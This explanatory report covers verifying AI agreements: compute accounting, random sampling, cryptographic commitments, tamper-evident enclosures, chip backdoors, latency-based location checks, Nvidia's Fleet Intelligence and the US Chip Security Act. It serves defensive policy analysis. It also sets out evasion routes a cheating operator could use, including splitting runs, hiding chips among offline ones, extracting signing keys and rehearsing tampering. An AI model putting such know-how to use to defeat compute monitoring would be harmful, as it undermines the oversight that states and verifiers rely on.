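# Tamper-Proof Hardware, On-Site Inspectors and Cryptographic Attestation for Verifying Advanced AI

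## What a verifier has to establish about AI development

Verifying an agreement about artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether a state or company keeps a rule it has accepted, usually by making violations likely to be detected. The party under inspection, called the operator, runs a data centre or develops a model. The verifier, which does the checking, can be another state, an international body, a regulator or an auditor. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arms this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. AI has no comparable system. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe more than 20 possible methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never been tested by a serious attempt to break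 them.

A state that holds back its own AI development while a rival continues may fall behind without gaining anything, so it has little reason to sign an agreement unless it can verify what the rival is doing.

### Chips, training and inference

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a file of numbers called weights, together with the code that applies them to an input. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions. One training run needs far more computing than one answer, but popular models give a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that inference already took up most AI computing.

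Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. To train a leading model, a developer links thousands of chips in a data centre, a building with heavy-duty power and cooling, and runs them for months. Computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, and an "H100-equivalent" is any hardware that matches the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the fleet of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 17 times its size two years before. OpenAI uses that fleet for research, training and serving its users. This makes verification harder, because the same hardware can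 do both permitted and forbidden work.

### Why verifiers count computing

Chips are easier to track than anything else that goes into a model. An engineer can copy weights, training data or code to another machine, so nobody can say with confidence how many copies exist, whereas a chip can only be in one place at a time. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing suitable for oversight. Large clusters are detectable because they take up space and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that an owner or a government can keep people from using them. Their output is quantifiable. Finally, very few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the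 lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

Baker and colleagues compare computing with the other things a verifier might try to account for. Electricity is hard to hide in large amounts, but most of it has nothing to do with AI. Data and algorithms fit on small devices. Skilled staff can work on many things, and more people can acquire the skills. Of these options, counting chips therefore intrudes least on unrelated activity. Testing a rival's public products would intrude even less, but it would miss any model the rival keeps private, and a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and serve a tamer model.

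Counting chips misses small jobs. The survey by Baker and colleagues covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. By checking computing at this scale, a verifier could confirm that 90% of a leading model's training data meets some standard. Confirming this for every document would be harder, because a developer needs little computing to add a few forbidden ones.

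### Two rivals and a limit

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that no developer on their territory may train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP unless the model passes agreed tests for dangerous abilities just before it reaches that limit. B wants a stronger model than the tests would allow, and it wants A to keep believing that it complies. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring computing, assumes this kind of opponent, who breaks the agreement only if he can still look compliant.

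The figure is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements with outright prohibitions starting at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above 10<sup>26</sup>. Baker and colleagues take the top speed of an H100 as 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and note that training commonly reaches about half of that. One chip therefore performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or 1.16 million chip-days. B could complete it in 116 days with 10,000 chips, or in about 12 days with 100,000.

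Speed therefore matters to A. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) holds that a good method gives reliable warning before the violator has gained any real advantage. An annual inspection might find traces of a twelve-day run, but up to a year after the run ended.

Verification ends with a finding. Enforcement covers how the verifying party responds, whether it imposes sanctions, drops its own restraint or does nothing, and a different institution may handle it. The IAEA, for instance, looks for violations and reports them to the UN Security Council, which decides on the response. Some hardware would combine verification and enforcement, because a chip that blocks unapproved jobs detects a violation and prevents it in one step.

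Verifying compliance with the rule does not establish that the rule makes anyone safer. B could train a dangerous model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without breaking the rule. Sastry and colleagues call the amount of computing used in training only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that states should ideally approve a detailed safety argument for each project. It works with a computing limit because the science of AI safety is not mature enough for anyone to specify what such an argument should contain. That is a fair reason to use the limit as an example, but it gives little reason to trust the limit. Choosing the right rule matters more as verification improves.

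### Four things to establish

The verification that Baker and colleagues describe starts with declarations. Operators report which large clusters they own and what they use them for, down to the weights, data and code. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the verifier must be able to test the reports without reading them. The IAEA checks whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues adapt that division into four sub-goals, each of which blocks one way for B to cheat.

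The verifier must establish that declared workloads ran as claimed. Otherwise B could report 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a run that used twice as much, or report a month of training as a month of answering users. The verifier needs evidence that running the declared code on the declared data produced the declared model.

Declared models must also have the required properties. B might describe its run truthfully but skip required tests or present a wrong test result, so the verifier has to examine the model or its test records. This sub-goal depends on accurate declarations, because the check fails if B hands over a weaker model in place of the real one.

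A verifier must account for all the computing done in known data centres, because B may find it easiest to run the forbidden job at night in a building that A's inspectors have already visited. In compute accounting, the verifier compares the total work the chips did with the total the operator declared. This comparison has to be precise. A fleet of 1.7 million H100s could complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 16 hours, using 0.2% of its yearly output. If A can measure that output only to within 1%, B could hide five forbidden runs a year within the error.

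Finally, the verifier has to establish that no large amount of computing is hidden, whether in a secret data centre or in chips scattered over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is where an agreement is most likely to fail. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Many of the rest can probably be traced too, but Koopmanschap and Barten still allow for about a million that nobody can trace, and they conclude that a determined state could conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. With a site at the lower end of that range, B would need 116 days to reach the agreed limit. If the limit were stricter, A would have to find a smaller site. At a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, B could reach it in the same time with 100 chips, which fit into a shipping container and need no conspicuous cooling.

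If all four sub-goals hold, B has not used large-scale computing to break the rule. If one fails, the others provide little assurance, because a rational cheater would choose the route least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a whole system by its weakest sub-goal. They add that B might split the forbidden run, doing half in unreported hours at a known site and half at a hidden one, with neither half large enough to stand out. To guard against this, they propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each sub-goal at half the level that counts as a violation overall.

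Some rules require less verification. A cap on how many chips a state may own requires only the search for hidden computing, because the cap applies regardless of what the chips do. The agreement between A and B covers only training, so A does not need to confirm every detail of B's inference, but it must confirm that the chips B assigned to inference were not used for training.

### Checking a sample

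No verifier can examine every chip or repeat every calculation. Random sampling makes this unnecessary, within limits. If a fraction *f* of the items is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance that all the false ones escape is about

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

because each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest item. The rule is older than AI and serves humbler purposes. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US agency that inspects meat and poultry, gives 300 samples for a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of items, and 2,995 samples for one that affects 0.1%. Roughly, the verifier needs 3/*f* checks for 95% confidence. The total number of items drops out of the formula as long as it is large, which is what makes sampling attractive for data centres that produce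 records by the billion.

The IAEA accepts a chance of detection below 95%. Geist (2017), *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, where a thief would have to replace 15 with dummies to obtain the quantity of uranium that counts as significant. Inspectors measure five assemblies, and a single dummy among them is enough to fail the inspection. By the rule above, they miss all the dummies with probability 0.85<sup>5</sup>, or 44%. That leaves a 56% chance of detection, which meets the agency's 50% target for this kind of material. The target for plutonium and highly enriched uranium is 90%.

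Suppose B uses 10,000 of its 1.7 million declared chips for forbidden work. That is 0.59% of the fleet, and A would have to check 508 chips at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This figure assumes that B cannot predict which chips A will pick and that a check reliably exposes a chip on forbidden work. B could also overstate the computing behind every legitimate job by 1% and use the difference for the secret model. Every record would then be false, but a check would reveal this only if A could measure a job's computing to better than 1%. IAEA inspectors face a similar problem, since they need far more precise instruments to detect that an item is missing a few per cent of its material than to detect that all of it is missing. Sampling cannot detect a hidden data centre, because A samples only from the declared chips.

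### Hashes, keys and signatures

Sampling also fails if B can rewrite its records after learning which ones A has chosen. Cryptographic hashes can prevent this with little effort. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. If B hands over the hashes of its records every day, it commits itself to their content without revealing it. When A later asks for a record, B must produce the file that matches the hash. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply this method to every message that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the cables compute the hashes, the operator keeps the messages, and the verifier can later challenge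 any of them in a secure checking facility. By the paper's calculation, a verifier making 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching misreporting of 0.1% of the records.

A digital signature also shows who approved a file. The signer holds a secret key, in effect a very long random number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer's computer calculates a code from the secret key and the file, and anyone with the public key can use that code to confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. A chip with its own secret key could sign statements about where it is or which software it has loaded.

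Neither tool ensures that a statement is true. B can hash a false record and sign a false report, and A gains only proof that B did so and can no longer change its account. If B's engineers extract the key from a chip, they can sign anything in the chip's name. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

### Three kinds of check

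Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, names three approaches that recur in the literature: tamper-proof chips, on-site human inspectors, and cryptographic signatures that authenticate data. Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers, which include whistleblowers and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the technical methods need years of research, and that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often substitute for them in the meantime. Some simpler checks may come sooner through export control. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, all feasible within about a year. They suggest that the same methods could help monitor international agreements.

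The three approaches also depend on one another. A chip's signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's protection of its signing key. If the chip can show signs of tampering but not prevent it, an inspector has to examine it in person.

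## Tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware

Most hardware security protects an owner's secrets from outsiders, but in verification the owner is the party who might tamper with the hardware. B owns the building and the servers, employs the technicians, and can open a machine whenever no inspector is present. If B's engineers can alter a monitoring circuit or copy a signing key without A noticing, A can no longer rely on any of the machine's reports.

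*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four degrees of protection. Hardware is tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to interfere with it. It is tamper-resistant if some of those attackers cannot afford to interfere with it but others can. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not prevent one. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to an intrusion, for example by erasing its keys.

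By this definition, whether a device is tamper-proof depends on who is attacking it. A box that keeps out every burglar may only delay a state. To call a device tamper-proof, A would have to know everything B's laboratories can do now and will be able to do while the device is in service. That knowledge goes out of date because the microscopes and ion beams that engineers use to examine and alter finished chips keep getting cheaper.

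A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security module they had obtained. The Belgian university KU Leuven (2025) reported an attack on highly protected cloud servers that requires only physical access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. Some products have improved, such as phones, which are much harder to break into than they were ten years ago. But in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that anyone will be able to give full assurance against a highly capable state soon, if ever. Tamper-proof hardware remains an aim, but an agreement can require hardware that shows evidence of tampering or responds to it, and inspectors can test for both.

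### Seals

A seal is a numbered strip, wire or coating that breaks or deforms when someone opens the cover beneath it. The inspector compares it with a record made at installation. Seals are cheap, and they make it risky to open machines in large numbers. If B tampered with 10,000 chips, the random sample of 508 described earlier would probably include at least one with a broken seal.

The same inspection would almost certainly miss a single theft. If B opens one machine to copy one chip's key, 508 random checks have a 0.03% chance of including that chip. Each chip therefore needs its own key, so that one theft gives B only one false identity.

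B can also buy the same seals and practise lifting or copying them until the result passes inspection, or look for a way in without opening the sealed cover. Even a seal that shows tampering does so only when someone checks it, which may be after the forbidden run is over.

### Enclosures that sense an intrusion

Sensors can monitor an enclosure for tampering between inspections. The usual design surrounds the hardware with a mesh of fine conductors, and a circuit inside continuously measures properties of the mesh such as resistance and capacitance. A drill or blade that damages the mesh changes the readings. O'Gara and colleagues also describe filling the enclosure with radio waves and measuring their reflections, which a hole or foreign object would change.

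Engineers can put the protective boundary around a chip, a server or a whole rack. A tight boundary leaves the connections outside it exposed. In 2023, assembly lines were reportedly rebuilding consumer graphics cards for AI data centres, which does not require attacking the chip itself. One defence is to pair the components, so that each checks the identity of the others and does not work with unrecognised parts. A wider boundary protects more of these connections, and an attacker would have to get through it before touching the motherboard. However, it also encloses more parts that can fail, and nobody may open the enclosure to repair them.

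AI chips are difficult to seal in a protective enclosure. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure must let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Sealing the chip also prevents technicians from replacing faulty parts. Even rare false alarms add up across a large cluster. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm every hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, a compliant operator would lose $30 million a year.

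The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h. The post is evidence of commercial interest, but it is not enough to establish how well the enclosures would resist tampering by a state.

### Erasing keys and disabling chips

The enclosure's response to a detected intrusion depends on what A wants to protect. To keep B from stealing a key, the device erases it (zeroization), as some commercial security modules already do. If the chip needs the erased key to start up, it also stops working. Stronger responses permanently disable the chip by blowing internal fuses, deleting the calibration data it needs to communicate, or physically damaging the silicon.

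Erasure works only if the sensors detect the attack and the circuit erases the key before the attacker obtains it. The sensors and the circuit both need power. If B could cut the power, open the box and switch it on again, the mesh would offer no protection, so the device needs a battery or an uninterrupted power supply, even during shipping.

An erased key also does not show who was at fault. B can blame a defective sensor, sometimes correctly. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, and that deterrence weakens if the operator can explain away every anomaly. The two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate an alarm.

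### Unclonable functions

Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two chips or enclosures. A physically unclonable function (PUF) measures some of these differences and derives a secret key from them. The device can recompute the key each time it starts, so it does not have to store it while the power is off.

The common type of physical unclonable function measures memory cells. It gives the chip an identity that is hard to copy, but it does not protect the rest of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version that measures the enclosure instead. Drilling through the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the right key from them or decrypt its stored data. This works without a battery. After start-up, the same circuit can monitor for intrusions and erase the key if it detects one.

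While the machine is running, however, the key is present in its electronics, and an attacker who can read it without disturbing the enclosure can decrypt everything the key protects. If the encrypted file is start-up software that is identical on every chip, a single leak of that software from the manufacturer would also let B restart any chip it had opened.

### An attacker with years to practise

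B can build a copy of A's whole arrangement and attack it in private. Cankaya expects a state to use only methods that have proved reliable in these rehearsals. Even so, B must get past every layer each time, and if it wants to look compliant, it must avoid even one visible failure. To alter 10,000 chips in servers of eight, B's engineers would have to open 1,250 servers. If each attempt has a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all 1,250 do is 0.999<sup>1250</sup>, or about 29%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Practice undermines that assumption, because a method that works perfectly on the copies may work on all 1,250 servers.

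Designers can shorten the time attackers have to practice. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips are used for about three years and that a new generation arrives every two years. If each generation fixes the known flaws, attackers have to start again. Protective layers can also trigger one another, making them harder to study one at a time. Cankaya still does not rely on any of these measures alone, and assumes there will be cameras, sensors or guards around the hardware for as long as it is in use.

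### What a security standard can certify

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the US government standard known as FIPS 140-3, sets four levels of protection for hardware that holds cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test products against these levels. AMD's guide to the standard, *Physical Security* (2024), describes the physical requirements for each level.

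| Level | Required physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, and a covering that hides the inner workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure with identifiable seals, and immediate erasure of unprotected secrets when someone tampers with a removable cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response across the entire enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

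The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most when the attacker owns the device and has time. Level 3 requires sensors only on the doors, so an attacker could go through a wall instead. Level 4 requires sensors on the walls too. The two upper levels also address attempts to disrupt a device by running it outside its normal operating range. Level 3 allows the manufacturer to test for this, but level 4 requires built-in protection.

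NIST's standard is designed to resist weaker adversaries than B. It covers sensitive but unclassified information, and its examples of adversaries are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. Its stated goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A state seeking a decisive lead in AI may value a successful attack far more than any attacker that a maker of banking equipment has to consider. NIST adds that meeting the standard does not guarantee that a module is secure. O'Gara and colleagues propose extending levels 3 and 4 for AI hardware, with further requirements for high-performance chips.

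### A chip compromised at the factory

Seals and enclosures protect a chip from changes after it arrives, but they don't help if somebody added a hidden function before delivery. Such a function, called a hardware Trojan or backdoor, could leak a key or switch off a monitor when it receives a particular signal, and the chip could behave normally in every test until then. A software update cannot remove a backdoor from a finished chip. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places this risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing.

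A verifier could look for hidden circuitry in a chip by working backwards through the manufacturing process. Designers first describe the circuit in a programming language for hardware. Software turns that description into a list of logic gates and their connections, and turns that list into a layout, a drawing of the shapes on every layer of the chip. The factory prints those shapes. A laboratory can strip a finished chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout. It must then establish that the layout implements the published design and nothing else.

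Chipmakers and patent lawyers already use parts of this process to investigate faults and copied designs, but Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to the design as an open problem. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with details a few nanometres wide. Rerunning the design software may produce a different layout each time, and modern design work can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Researchers have also had little reason to solve the problem, because they usually trust the designer and suspect only the factory. A verifier who distrusts both must also search the published design for backdoors, which requires the designer to disclose valuable secrets.

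Even comparing images of a chip with its design layout has failed to reveal changes on older chips. The cryptology association IACR (2022) announced an experiment in which one team made small changes to four chips and another team tried to find them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the second team missed changes on the smallest chips, which used 28-nanometre technology, much coarser than that of current AI chips.

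In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images to test whether better microscopes would help. Their improved method caught every planted change. But in all four chips they also found pairs of standard building blocks that perform different functions yet look identical or nearly identical, and they showed that an attacker could build a working backdoor from such pairs. The chip made with the smallest technology had the most pairs. Other imaging methods might distinguish some of them, at a high cost. A cheaper remedy is for designers to avoid these building blocks, which takes little extra space and barely slows the chip. However, this requires a cooperative designer. Cankaya also points to an older demonstration of a backdoor that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon and leaves the layout intact.

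Hardening a chip's layout in advance does not fully prevent backdoors either. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to leave no room for a backdoor in layouts for 7-nanometre chips, but three attackers still found room for one in the best layouts.

Scanning destroys the chip, so the verifier can only check a sample. As *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out, a factory may alter only part of a batch, so finding a few clean chips does not prove that the rest are clean. Destroying a sample of 508 chips would cost about $15 million at $30,000 each, a small sum compared with the fleet's value of about $51 billion. Laboratory time is the tighter limit. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the part of the chip that handles security, and stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer. The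 verifier would still need to confirm that the security module controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and found that none is sufficient alone. They propose using several layers of checks and reserving the most demanding ones for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm.

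### Replacing chips or retrofitting them

Even if engineers produced an AI chip with protection that both A and B accepted, the chips already in data centres would still lack it, and nobody can repair a flaw in their circuits. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacing them with 4 million chips at $30,000 each, or $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million AI chips in the world would cost roughly $600 billion, although many older ones are worth less. New designs also take years to reach production, and factories make more unprotected chips in the meantime.

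Retrofitting leaves the chips in place and adds protection around them, such as an enclosure or a separate monitoring device. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such system, a guard processor in a tamper-responding enclosure, in less than two years. A year later, Baker and colleagues wrote that suitable server enclosures still had to be designed and manufactured. Cankaya wants a retrofit to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which for a $30,000 chip means less than $3,000 and ideally less than $300. The added devices can be simple, and their makers can put security first, whereas the maker of an AI chip loses sales if security slows the chip down or delays its release.

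A retrofit cannot make a compromised chip trustworthy. Its designers have to assume that the chip may produce false reports of its own work and check it from outside, which is less precise than using a trustworthy circuit inside the chip. Retrofitting is still probably the better option for the first years of an agreement, because A can start with the hardware B already has. Protected chips could then replace the old ones as they wear out. Chips have a working life of about three years, so most of the fleet could change over without a special replacement programme, but A would have to see the old chips destroyed, or B could assemble them again somewhere else.

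## Checking where the chips are

B could move 10,000 chips by lorry from a declared data centre to a secret one and start a forbidden run there, all without tampering with them. A therefore needs to know where each registered chip is, preferably without sending an inspector.

The United States already has a version of this problem. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and US officials suspect smugglers of evading the rule through companies in other countries. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that prosecutors are also looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company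 that bought from Nvidia, took part in smuggling, which Megaspeed denies. These cases have pushed Nvidia and Congress towards location checks, which an agreement between A and B could also use.

### Measuring distance by delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. The verifier sets up a server, known as a landmark, in a place it trusts. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. The server stops the clock, checks the signature with the chip's public key and calculates the greatest possible distance:

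*d* ≤ *ct*/2

Here *d* is the distance to the chip, *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. The number has to be new each time, or B could have the chip sign answers in advance and leave them on a computer beside the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and a valid reply arrives after 3 milliseconds. Light covers 900 km in that time, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 450 km away. Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds, so a chip in Hong Kong could not have sent that reply.

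B can delay a reply but cannot speed it up beyond this limit, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A slow reply proves very little, since a busy network may have caused it. The verifier can repeat the challenge and keep the fastest reply, because one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is near. It can also use several servers. Each reply puts the chip inside a circle around one server, so the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Delaying a reply only makes its circle larger.

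Real networks also make the circles larger. Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip at the end of a straight 300 km cable also takes 3 milliseconds to reply. The verifier can't safely use this slower speed to shrink the circle to 300 km, because B could send the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost the full speed of light. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign adds another 150 km to the radius. If the verifier subtracts a typical signing time, B can make the chip sign faster and place it farther away than the verifier calculates.

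This precision is often good enough for export control, which only requires knowing which country a chip is in. Getting enough precision is harder near a border. If a data centre is 150 km from a forbidden country, a server beside the data centre must receive the chip's reply in less than 1 millisecond, including signing time, to rule out that the chip is in that country.

An agreement between A and B requires much more, because all of B's chips may legally be in B's territory and A wants to know whether they are in the declared building. Even a reply within 0.1 milliseconds shows only that a chip is within 15 km of the server, so it could be in another building. A would also have to place its servers near the data centres, in B's territory, and make sure that nobody moved or altered them. Signal delay could reveal that B had moved chips across the country, but A would need cameras or inspectors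 to establish that B had not moved them to a nearby building.

### Locating a key

The calculation gives the distance to whatever signed the challenge. If B copies a chip's secret key onto a cheap computer in Singapore, that computer can answer on time while the chip works in Hong Kong. The check therefore relies on how well the chip protects its key. If the key is in a separate component on the circuit board, B may not need to copy it. B could leave that component behind and move the rest, unless the chip won't run without it.

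The AI chip's own key must also sign the server's challenge within the measured time. Suppose instead that the server measures the delay to a monitoring program on an ordinary processor, and the program asks the chip for its identity separately. B could run the program in Singapore and have it fetch the identity from a chip in Hong Kong over a slower connection. The server would then receive a genuine identity and measure a short delay, but the two would come from different machines.

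Relaying the challenge does not help B. A computer in Singapore can forward the number to Hong Kong, but the signal still takes time to travel there.

Smugglers can also keep a chip from responding by disconnecting it from the internet, so the verifier needs a register of all the chips that should respond. Challenging them takes little work, since a fleet of 1.7 million chips, each challenged once a day, requires about 20 challenges per second. Accounting for the chips that don't respond takes more. If 1% of the fleet is switched off or under repair at any time, 17,000 chips will fail to respond, more than the 10,000 that B wants to hide among them. Someone would have to count those chips in person, or B would have to reconnect them within an agreed time.

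A single answer also shows the chip's location only at the moment the chip responds. With one challenge a year, B could answer from the declared site, move the chip and complete the 116-day run before the next challenge. Frequent challenges at unpredictable times prevent this.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that was voluntary at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning newer cloud companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips. The requirement does not extend to every foreign cloud provider or to companies that run chips for their own use, and the announcement gives no starting date. According to Nvidia, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then, or about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips.

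The free, open-source tool also monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia's announcement does not explain how the tool locates chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a small program on the customer's servers that collects data about the chips. The system combines these data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate where the equipment is.

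This kind of estimate is weaker than the limit from a signed challenge. Data from the customer's server can be false, and a delay firmly limits the chip's distance only if the chip signs the reply with its protected key within that time. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. That suits an honest customer who wants to prove where the chips are. A verifier facing B would need to know how the tool performs when the customer is trying to cheat, and Nvidia's announcement includes no test of that.

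Nvidia has some power over its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Customers may also accept monitoring to get a licence. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers in Malaysia get approval for chips. Smugglers who buy second-hand or through a front company have no such reason to cooperate, although a missing chip might lead investigators to the company that first bought it. Nvidia also plans to continue its own visits to customers' sites.

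### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would legally require such checks for exported AI chips. It was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) records that the committee approved it on 26 March 2026, which sent it to the full House. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Business Times reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the defence bill included the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and did not yet have a bill number.

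The original bill, archived as AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before export. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the defence bill. It requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, and it lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds.

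| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Required mechanism | Location verification | Any approved means of detecting illegal diversion |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Study of ways to verify workloads | Required | Not listed |
| Study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips | Required | Not listed |

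One approved mechanism is a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site. Another is a periodic attestation, here a company's formal statement that all the chips are accounted for. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to such a company or satisfy Commerce that it is reliable. The American company or its subsidiary must also keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including repair and disposal. A third is the delay method, or "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the Act would not necessarily lead to electronic tracking of every exported chip.

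The three options offer very different protection against B. An attestation depends on the company being honest and knowing what its staff do. An audit provides independent evidence, but the bill does not require surprise visits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that a site's operators can prepare for a visit they expect. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection holds, because B could bring chips back for a scheduled inventory and remove them afterwards. Frequent pings would make this harder. Commerce could combine pings with audits, and would need to do so for a state like B.

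Huizenga's amendment also lets Commerce keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and demand the information needed to maintain it. This may be more useful to a future agreement than any single ping, because without a register nobody knows which chips are missing. But the register is optional, and so is a rule requiring companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm. The committee's March version, as Rehman quotes it, required these reports.

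The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. That is a small increase in staff for an office that might also have to follow up on thousands of chips that fail to report, so exporters and their customers would probably do most of the checking.

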